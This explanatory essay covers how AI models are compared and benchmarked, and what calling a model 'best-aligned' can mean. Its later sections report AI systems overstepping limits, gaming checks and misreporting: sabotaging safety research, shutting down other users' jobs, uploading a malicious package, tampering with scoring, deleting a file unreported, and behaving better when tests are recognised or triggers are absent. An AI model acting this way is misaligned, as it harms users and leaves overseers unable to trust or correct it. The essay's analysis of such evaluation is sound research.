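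Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Companies measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code, and the loss figure doesn't reflect those gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broader index of capability.

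*TasteVal* supports Kaplan's point. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss changed little over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Measured against the same human experts, the compute multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 0.28 for GPT-5.2. A limit on loss just below GPT-4's level could have allowed most of that progress towards human experts.

Kaplan also worries that companies unable to improve pretraining would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous, and could use the time to invent better training methods. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as among the best such models overall (52%, with a 95% interval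 from 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because companies would put more effort into the methods it still allowed.

The numbers also aren't comparable between companies, because each company tests its models on its own private code and models differ in how they divide text into pieces. A loss of 0.8 at both OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore describe quite different models. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful for following the progress of one company's models.

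Several of these objections apply mainly to loss on its own, whereas Pachocki proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements. Adding direct tests of what models can do would help with the gap left by reinforcement learning. But if those tests compare models with people, the companies will again have to agree on which people to use for the comparison.

### Should models compete with people at all?

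Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers should focus less on whether AI beats humans and more on how well the two work together. They think tests that reward a model for beating a person encourage companies to build replacements for workers, and neglect skills that matter in a partner, such as asking questions, admitting uncertainty and helping people learn. They cite Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that the most accurate AI system isn't always the best teammate, because people can find it hard to predict when it will be wrong.

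Suppose that system A is right in 90% of cases, and its mistakes look so much like its correct answers that a person checking its work catches none of them. System B is right in 85% of cases, but its user notices and corrects two thirds of its mistakes. With their users checking, A stays at 90% and B reaches 95%. A test of the systems alone would rank A above B, which is the wrong order for anyone who plans to use them with supervision.

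The claim that these contests push companies towards replacing workers is harder to establish. Companies have a financial reason to automate work, whatever researchers measure. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which the share of tasks classed as helping people, rather than doing the work for them, rose from 47% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. Contests between humans and AI were still the normal way to test models during that time, which suggests that their effect isn't overwhelming, though they may still have some.

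Kulveit and colleagues still want AI to be tested on its own. Such tests are cheap and fast, so they suit a first check of every new model, while trials with real people could be reserved for systems close to release. Some systems also work without a human partner. A driverless car has to be safe when no one inside is ready to take the wheel, and comparing it with human drivers is relevant because it often replaces one. Comparison with humans is also relevant to dangerous abilities. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace a rare specialist, which nobody can judge without some idea of what the specialist can do.

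Testing people and AI together also requires a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first trial that gives real software problems to people alone, AI alone, and people and AI working together, either at the same time or in turns. The value of the partnership is the difference between its results and those of the people or the AI alone, so it depends on who takes part. A beginner may gain a lot from a model that only slows an expert down, and someone who has used AI every day for two years may gain more than an equally good programmer who hasn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore recommend finding a way to measure people's skill at working with AI before relying on such trials.

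## What can a benchmark score or ranking show without a named comparison?

Examiners faced this question long before anyone tested AI models. In ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), the education researcher James Popham traces the modern debate to a 1963 article by the psychologist Robert Glaser. During the Second World War, Glaser had tested trainee bomber crews by comparing each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees. This suited the military, which wanted the best applicants for a limited number of places. Glaser later worked with teaching materials that developers revised until almost every student learned the subject. When almost all students score close to 100%, a teacher learns very little from ranking them, so Glaser proposed interpreting each score as a measure of what the student could do.

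Popham gives the example of a spelling test that samples from 250 difficult words. A pupil spells 90% of the sampled words correctly. A norm-referenced interpretation compares the pupil's score with a group's scores, and might put the pupil at the 98th percentile of a weak group or the 30th percentile of a strong one. A criterion-referenced interpretation is that the pupil can spell about 90% of the 250 words, however well anyone else did. The same test allows both interpretations, so Popham thinks people should apply the two labels to interpretations and not to tests.

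Glaser used "criterion" to mean either a body of knowledge or a desired level of performance. Popham prefers the first meaning. "The model gives harmful replies to 2% of these prompts" is criterion-referenced in that sense, because it describes performance on a defined set of situations. Judging whether 2% is acceptable requires a pass mark, which is a criterion in the second sense.

### Imagining the candidate who just passes

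Medical schools often set pass marks by a method that William Angoff, an American testing researcher, outlined in 1971 in only nine sentences. Examiners imagine a "minimally acceptable person" and go through the paper deciding which questions that person could answer. The number of such questions is the pass mark. In a footnote, Angoff suggested estimating probabilities instead:

pass mark = sum of the probabilities that a minimally acceptable person answers each question correctly

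If an examiner's estimates for five questions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, they add up to a pass mark of 3 out of 5. A panel then averages its members' pass marks. Angoff wanted a standard that didn't depend on how candidates performed, and pointed out that a panel could set one before anybody took the test.

*Angovian Methods for Standard Setting in Medical Education* (Chapman, 2014) argues that the footnote reintroduces comparison. To estimate that a borderline student has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, examiners have to consider how such students usually do, and many panels also look at real results. If students improved, the estimates would probably rise. Chapman proposes instead that examiners identify the questions that test something every passing student must know, and count only those. They could do this by thinking about patients, without picturing a student.

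Even under Angoff's footnote method, a candidate who scores 4 passes and one who scores 2 fails, whatever the other candidates do. Each candidate is compared with an imaginary person, much as Broome could treat a fixed limit as a comparison with an imaginary system. No More Marking's *Can criterion referencing work* suggests that every criterion may rest on a norm, and gives the example of a Saami unit of length based on how far a reindeer walks before urinating. But as with the metre, a unit's origin doesn't determine what people compare when they use it. Chapman's objection is more serious, because examiners who think about recent students each year are changing the unit.

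### A mark scheme for medical advice

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle conversations about health, works like an exam with a very long mark scheme. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 48,562 criteria, covering matters such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each one a value between −10 and +10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. An AI grader decides which criteria a reply meets:

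score for a conversation = points for the criteria met ÷ total positive points available

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations. It is criterion-referenced in Popham's sense, but it has no pass mark, and the average can be high despite a serious failure. Suppose a reply earns 10 points for sending the patient to hospital, 5 for asking about other medicines and 5 for a clear explanation, and loses 8 for recommending a dangerous dose. A reply that only sends the patient to hospital scores 50%, while one that does all three but also recommends the dangerous dose scores 60%.

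In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, based on conversations that physicians had with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in the ChatGPT for Clinicians product. Doctors scored 43.7, which would be a fail if 50 were the pass mark, even though they answered questions in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access.

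The scores are low partly because OpenAI made the test hard. In its paper, *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI says it chose examples partly because they were difficult for its latest models. About a third came from doctors who were trying to find the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appeared 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would have. If a model scored 30 on the hardest tenth of ordinary conversations and 80 on the rest, its average in ordinary use would be 75. Raising the hardest conversations from 10% to 35% of the test would cut that to 62.5. A model's score therefore depends partly on which questions were hard for OpenAI's models, even though the criteria for a good answer don't depend on other models.

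An older subset, HealthBench Hard, consists of 1,000 conversations on which leading models scored below 32%. Designers of norm-referenced tests choose questions in a similar way, because a question that everyone gets right doesn't help to rank anyone. Such a question can still be worth keeping, because a hospital would like to know that every model recognises a heart attack, even though this doesn't help it choose between them.

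A score also depends on the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) graded one model with Gemma 4 31B instead of OpenAI's usual grader, and the model's score on a subset about critical behaviour was 6.4 points below the one OpenAI had published. Gemma agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another, so it wasn't obviously the worse grader. The paper compares models only when the same grader has marked them.

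Long replies can also meet more criteria just by including more material. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 67.9 on HealthBench Professional before a correction for length and 57.8 after it. On HealthBench Hard, the correction takes about 16 points from KMed-31B, whose replies average 4,100 characters, and adds about 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose replies average 1,700. This changes how KMed-31B ranks against the two proprietary models in the report. Comparing more models won't settle whether brevity is part of a good medical answer, because that is a question about the criterion.

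### Why the preferred answer may still be bad

Chatbot Arena, a public website, does without a mark scheme. Visitors write a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. To turn such votes into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, θ:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The formula uses only the difference between two strengths. If we add the same number *k* to every strength, the difference is (θᵢ + *k*) − (θⱼ + *k*), which is still θᵢ − θⱼ. Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 therefore predict the same votes as strengths of −8, −9 and −10. Three excellent models could produce the same results as three terrible ones, and collecting more votes wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

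Statisticians have to fix the scale by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes all the strengths add up to zero. A positive strength then means only that a model is stronger than the average of those in the pool. If Pigden's poisonous fly-sprays were rated this way, the less poisonous ones would have positive strengths too.

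Developers face the same problem when they train a reward model, an AI model that scores replies so that another model can learn to produce better ones. The training data usually consist of pairs of replies to the same prompt, labeled to show which one people preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the scores of all replies to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, and the constant can be different for every prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a diagnosis therefore doesn't show that the poem is the better reply, or that either is any good.

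Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the zero by letting people reject every reply. They call this an outside option. In their model, the reward for a reply is:

reward = ln(share of people who choose the reply ÷ share who reject them all)

A reply has a positive reward if people choose it more often than they reject everything. The table applies the formula to two invented prompts.

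| Prompt | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Hard | 10% | 6% | 84% | −2.13 | −2.64 |

In both rows, 62.5% of the people who choose a reply choose A, and A's reward is 0.51 higher than B's. A ranking based on those choices alone would be the same for both prompts, although most people find neither reply to the hard prompt acceptable.

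This matters for systems that write several replies and show the user only the one with the highest score. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable replies that got through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. Using the outside option as a cut-off reduced such failures by 70%. Rho and Lee let the cut-off vary with the prompt, because people accept small mistakes in a story more readily than in a factual answer. Acceptability then depends on the request and on the people judging the reply, but not on a comparison with another model.

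### Voters who become harder to please

Chatbot Arena has an outside option, a button for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, assume that voters press it when even the better reply falls below their personal threshold. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions didn't change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Across the fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, and it rose for every pair.

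In 2024, voters who picked one reply over the other chose the stronger model's at a steady rate. The models on the site had meanwhile improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all models was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

Chen and colleagues can't completely rule out that people were asking harder questions, because they had no access to the text of the prompts. But after they adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. On easy prompts in English, it was 1.30 points a month. Voters they could follow over time became harsher, although they could identify voters only by network address. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

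People's standards probably rose as they got used to better AI. The change seems gradual, since seeing a strong model in one vote didn't make people harsher in the next. People may thus judge a reply against the models they know, even when the button they press mentions no other model. Chen and colleagues suggest correcting for this by keeping some unchanged models on the site and subtracting the change in verdicts on them. This correction reduced the average rise for frequently judged models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, but it also made the verdict depend on a comparison with those named models.

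### Win rates and the pool of opponents

Leaderboards often convert Bradley–Terry strengths into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

A model rated 1100 should win 36% of its contests against a model rated 1200 and 64% against one rated 1000, or 50% overall if it meets each equally often. Against models rated 1000 and 900, the same model should win 64% and 76%, or 70% overall. A company that advertises a 70% win rate without naming the opponents could be describing an average model in a weak field.

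Ratings correct for the strength of the opponents, so the model's rating is 1100 in both pools. They still partly depend on the pool, because the scale needs a zero. Suppose a site has models rated 1200, 1100 and 1000 and always keeps the average at 1100. If somebody adds a model 400 points below the worst, the site has to raise every rating by 125 points to restore the average. The middle model goes from 1100 to 1225 without getting any better. Keeping one unchanged model at a fixed rating would avoid this.

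### Choosing one opponent for everybody

Comparing every pair of models takes a lot of computation, so popular tests such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use an AI judge to compare each model with a single baseline model. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of baseline matters. They had five AI judges compare every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, for a total of more than 850,000 comparisons, and checked how closely the ranking from each possible baseline matched the ranking from all the pairs.

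With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model. The ranking it produced had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, which means that about 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with a correlation of 0.818 and about 21 pairs in the wrong order. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts provide little information about how the others compare with each other. Very weak baselines have the opposite problem, because nearly every model beats them.

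Comparing two models through even a good baseline takes many prompts. To detect reliably that one model beats another 55% of the time, researchers need about 617 prompts on which the two get different results against the baseline. With o3 as the baseline, the results differ on only 45% of prompts, so researchers would need 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as the test contains. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing models directly when there are only two or three of them. A developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one can compare the two without a baseline.

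A single baseline is also a problem if the judge's preferences are circular, for example if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such circles in AlpacaEval. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they found circles on 4% to 8% of prompts, depending on which three models they compared. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found them on 21% to 23%. The order of the replies influenced both judges but didn't explain every case.

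The circles largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the prompts, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their contests with each other, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. On the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%, so no set of ratings can reproduce all three results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that, in general, exact ratings exist only if the differences in log-odds add up to zero around every circle of models. Here the sum is off by about 0.19.

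Small inconsistencies can still reorder models that are close together. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% of models kept their rank between any two of these rankings. This measure is strict, because two adjacent models that swap places both count as having moved. When every model was compared with every other one, the ranking agreed better with human votes on Chatbot Arena, and the Kendall correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Comparing all pairs makes the ranking depend less on any one opponent, but it still depends on which models are included.

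### When attack success rates are comparable

Naming the comparator isn't enough if the two numbers measure different things. Safety testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that comparing such rates is meaningful if they estimate quantities that are worth comparing and do so accurately.

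A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition. Comparisons of attack success rates can fail it similarly. If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, a test that allows one attempt per request will give a success rate of about 1%. A test that allows 100 independent attempts, and counts a success if any of them works, will give about 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The higher rate came from the best of 392 replies to each request, and the lower one from a single reply. That difference alone makes it impossible to tell which method was more effective.

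The choice of requests can make a rate inaccurate. In one published set, testers treated ten requests about politics as violations of an AI company's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten would clearly break the rules if answered, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model could therefore score badly by giving acceptable answers.

Judges can also make different mistakes about different models:

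expected measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Here *t* is the share of harmful replies that the judge correctly flags, and *f* is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful replies 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. If *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% for the first system, and *t* is 90% and *f* is 30% for the second, the measured rates of harmful replies are 46% and 60%. The second system looks considerably worse even though the two are equally safe.

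A comparison between two models is not always easier to establish than a claim about one. A bathroom scale with a faulty zero can still show which of two people is heavier because it is off by the same amount for both. Similarly, a judge can reliably rank two models only if its errors affect both equally. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately on each system and correcting for any difference in its errors.

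### Putting models and tests on one scale

Exam designers have a way to compare candidates who sat different papers. Item response theory, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes it, places people's abilities and the difficulty of questions on a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did something similar with 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks:

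score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. This is almost the Bradley–Terry formula, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. Two models that have never been run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

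The formula's zero point is arbitrary, as in Bradley–Terry, and so is its unit. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 2.65 should score 79%. The prediction stays the same if we add 10 to both the capability and the difficulty, or if we double both and halve the slope. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit. They did so by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about language, to 0 and its slope to 1.

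A benchmark, rather than the average model, sets the scale's zero and unit. Adding a hundred weak models to the data therefore wouldn't automatically raise the other models' scores, as it would on a leaderboard that holds the average constant. The capability number is criterion-referenced to the extent that it predicts how a model will do on particular tests. But a different benchmark would have given different numbers, and Ho and colleagues concede that the estimate of about 2.6 for GPT-5 isn't very informative by itself.

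One suggested way to interpret a model's score is to measure it in jumps from GPT-4, at 1.60, to GPT-5, at 2.65. O1-mini, at 2.16, is then about half a jump better than GPT-4. This is useful to people who have used both GPT models, but it relies on two named comparators. It also assumes that one number can represent a model's abilities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on an image-based geography test, but their overall scores show neither difference.

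The other way is to convert capability into the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues found a fairly close relationship between capability and task length, which puts GPT-4 at tasks of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 at about 3 hours. A reader who has never used either model can understand those figures, but they depend on which people researchers timed, since a task that takes an expert 20 minutes may take a beginner all day.

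## What does it mean to call a model the best-aligned so far?

Ho and colleagues could place models on one scale of capability because many of those models had taken the same tests. Alignment has no accepted scale like this, but developers still rank models by how aligned they are. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, "by a significant margin". Two sentences later, Anthropic wrote that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

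Both claims compare the model with those Anthropic had released by then, so different comparison classes can't explain how both could be true. Both can be true because the first is about how the model tends to behave, and the second is about how much harm its misbehaviour could do. Anthropic compares this to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger, because seasoned guides are hired for harder climbs and lead clients to more dangerous parts of the mountain.

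### What Anthropic measured

Most of the tests compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model. Attempts to get help with harmful projects succeeded less than half as often with Mythos Preview, and behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half.

The broadest test was an automated audit of about 1,150 scenarios. In each session, an investigator model set up the scenario, played the user and probed the model under test. A judge model scored the behaviour on several dozen measures, such as flattery, reckless use of tools and self-preservation. Anthropic ran every scenario twice, once with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview graded itself in half of its sessions. Anthropic saw no sign of favouritism. No measure showed Mythos Preview doing significantly worse than an older model under one investigator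 and significantly better under the other.

To compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models, Anthropic used Petri 2.0, a smaller public version of the audit, with judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic tested only an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which ranked at or near the top on the safety measures. This result supports "among the best-aligned models in the world", while the tests against older Claude models support "the best-aligned of ours", and Anthropic's wording keeps the two claims separate.

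Mythos Preview did not do better than Anthropic's other models on every test. Outside testers showed models the records of an AI agent that had begun to sabotage AI safety research, and checked whether the models would continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for an earlier version of Mythos Preview. It never started such sabotage unprompted, and the testers doubted that models would often meet this situation in real use. Still, "best-aligned" here means better in most of the respects that Anthropic measured, not in all of them.

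The worst incidents came from everyday use inside the company. A researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down every user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. The audit had given little sign of them because long sessions on networked computers are hard to imitate in an audit. The audit scores were therefore based on a set of situations that left out many of the ones that turned out to matter most.

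### How a more careful model can do more harm

Anthropic gives three reasons why a more capable model is riskier. It can do more damage when it misbehaves, its methods are harder for people to follow, and people trust it with more work and watch it less. A simple formula covers the first and third:

expected harm = unsupervised actions × failure rate × average harm per failure

Suppose a new model has a tenth of the old one's failure rate, but takes twenty times as many unsupervised actions and does five times as much damage when it fails.

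| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised actions a month | 1 million | 20 million | × 20 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | ÷ 10 |
| Failures a month | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Average damage per failure | $1,000 | $5,000 | × 5 |
| Expected damage a month | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | × 10 |

The new model's total expected damage is ten times higher, although it is ten times less likely to fail on any given action and its expected damage per action is 5 cents instead of 10. A customer with a single task should prefer the new model, but a company that answers for all 20 million actions faces more expected damage than before. Similarly, robotaxis that crash less often per mile can still increase the total number of crashes if they add enough miles.

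These figures are invented, and they assume a larger improvement than the "more than half" that Anthropic reported for misuse and deception. If the failure rate only halved, doubling the number of actions would cancel the gain, even if severity stayed the same.

The second reason, that people find a capable model's methods harder to follow, adds another factor to the formula. If safeguards stopped 90% of the old model's failures before they did damage but only 80% of the new one's, the ratio between the two would rise from 10 to 20.

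Because risk depends partly on how a model is used, a company can reduce it without changing the model. If the new model in the table took only 2 million unsupervised actions a month, its expected damage would equal the old one's. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work, mainly because the model is so good at breaking into software. Anthropic also urged them not to use it where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse.

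A tenfold rise also doesn't show whether the total is large. If the earlier risk had been one in a million, ten times as much would still be only one in 100,000. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the card, estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. It puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", which gives both an absolute level and a comparison.

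### Do better scores show better alignment?

Some critics reject even the first claim. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares the model with a candidate in imperial China's civil service exams. The cleverest candidate will probably write the best essays on Confucian ethics, whatever their character, because predicting what an examiner wants takes ability. Yudkowsky thinks Anthropic could truthfully have announced "new high scores on our alignment benchmarks" but not that the model was its most aligned.

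Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the early incidents were warnings that something was wrong inside the model, and that Anthropic trained away the visible signs without understanding the cause. He wouldn't call the model "even slightly" aligned.

A better score could hide worse behaviour. In an invented example, an old model misbehaves in 2% of situations, whether or not it is being tested. A new model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 10% of all other situations. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate is 1%, half the old model's, although its rate in real use is five times as high as the old model's.

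Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. If it behaved perfectly in all of those, but without that suspicion would have misbehaved as often as in the other 71%, its real rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.4 times the measured rate. A measured rate half of Opus 4.6's would then correspond to a real rate about 70% of Opus 4.6's, so awareness of tests could exaggerate the improvement but not account for all of it. However, the method may miss some suspicions, and Anthropic hadn't applied it to earlier models.

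Test results can also mislead even when a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Qureshi, summarising research by Owain Evans, describes models that pass standard safety evaluations but misbehave when something in the context triggers them. Evaluators who don't know the trigger may never include it, however many ordinary prompts they try.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied to Soares that the system card had been fairly open about the limits of its methods. In the card, Anthropic warns that those methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems. Soares wanted a plainer warning that nobody knows what is going on inside the model, that complex mechanisms govern it in ways people don't understand, and that modest changes in its options might radically change its behaviour. Thomas roughly 50%, 75% and 40% agreed with those statements, respectively, and rejected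 the idea that current alignment is meaningless.

Anthropic can also answer part of the exam objection. It says that, apart from its review of training itself, none of the assessments used the same prompts or detailed scenario designs as training, so the model hadn't simply practised for them. It also examined internal evidence as well as outward behaviour. Some of that evidence was worrying, because it suggested that when the model took a forbidden action, it often recognised that the action was forbidden.

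Mowshowitz is closer to Soares but finds him too demanding, and thinks current alignment is useful though far from sufficient. This seems right if "aligned" means behaving well in the kinds of situations people have tested. The card is good evidence that Mythos Preview behaves better than Opus 4.6 in those situations, but much weaker evidence about what it would do with more power or in unfamiliar situations. This kind of evidence also gets weaker as models get better at working out what examiners want. Anthropic relies partly on its experience with older models, which would probably have shown signs of dangerous goals if they had any. It gives that argument less weight than before, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was unusually large.

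### Aligned with what?

"Best-aligned of our models" specifies which models are being compared, but not what they are aligned with. The word "loyal" on its own leaves both details open. A spy is loyal to some country, and may also be loyal for a spy, meaning more loyal than most spies are. Readers need to be told both the country and the comparison group, because they can't infer one from the other.

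Researchers fill the first gap in different ways. The dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* describes misaligned agents as pursuing goals that differ from what their operators intend. Anthropic uses the values in Claude's constitution. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) treats misalignment as a probability that depends on a group of agents and a particular problem. One of its examples is a system that recommends products to shoppers. If it promotes whatever earns the retailer the most profit, it may be well aligned with the retailer and badly aligned with a customer who wants the cheapest kettle.

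Changing what the models are supposed to be aligned with can reverse a ranking even when the comparison class stays the same. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 requests, of which 50 are for help with fraud. Model A carries out all of them, while model B refuses the 50 and carries out the rest. On alignment with users' intentions, A scores 100% and B 95%. On alignment with a document that forbids fraud, A scores 95% and B 100%. Calculating each percentage requires choosing what the model should be aligned with, but doesn't require a second model.

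The standard that models are judged against also has to stay the same over time. If a developer rewrites its document and trains the next model on the new version, judging both models by the new version will favour the newer model. Anthropic had published an updated constitution shortly before the Mythos Preview card, so it matters which text each comparison used.

### A definition that compares no models

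Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report defines misalignment without mentioning any other model. Mowshowitz quotes the definition in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It applies to a computation, a particular piece of processing that a model does in a given context, which is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

1. A reasonable person who fully understood what was going on would judge it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or contrary to the model's constitution.
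2. It affects the model's output, or plausibly could.

The definition refers to a reasonable person's judgement and to the constitution, so it has an object, but it has no comparison class. Every model could in principle be free of misaligned computations, just as every fly-spray on sale could be good, but only one model can be the best-aligned.

Anthropic's definition is also consistent with part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It covers misaligned computation whether or not anyone can observe it, so a model that schemes internally counts as misaligned even if its answer looks harmless. The exam objection therefore applies to Anthropic's evidence, because the definition already distinguishes good alignment from good scores.

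Mowshowitz likes the definition but would replace "constitution" with a term that fits other companies' documents, and would excuse actions that break a rule for a good enough reason. Soares points out a gap in the definition, which doesn't count carelessness by itself as misalignment, even though an AI that carelessly creates a swarm of helper agents could end up with misaligned helpers.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed an incident from a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had gone to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly said it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make this clearer, it still took offensive actions. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, and its reasons would hold even if every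 rival model had behaved worse.

A definition of misaligned computations isn't enough to rank models, because one model might have a hundred trivial lapses in a million tasks and another a single disastrous one. The Risk Report deals with this by adding up the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that nothing prevents. If Anthropic's models were ranked by such a total instead of by how often they misbehave, the order might reverse, with Mythos Preview at the bottom of those released by April.

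Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's arguments still supported "very low", and it chose the higher level because it had become less certain. This fits Möller, Hansson and Peterson's view that uncertainty makes something less safe even when the best estimate of its risk stays the same.

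### First in the ranking, or good enough to release

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public ranking of how often AI agents cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says the test has 25 scenarios and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it.

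The table shows seven of the twenty models. Most of the figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from Faisal. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports the figures for Claude and Grok.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
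| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash in situations like these, which matters to a company choosing between them. It doesn't show that 0.8% is low enough. If the same rate held in real work, an agent that did 10,000 tasks a day would cheat on 80 of them. The figure is also an average over 25 scenarios, so the rate in one of them could be 20%.

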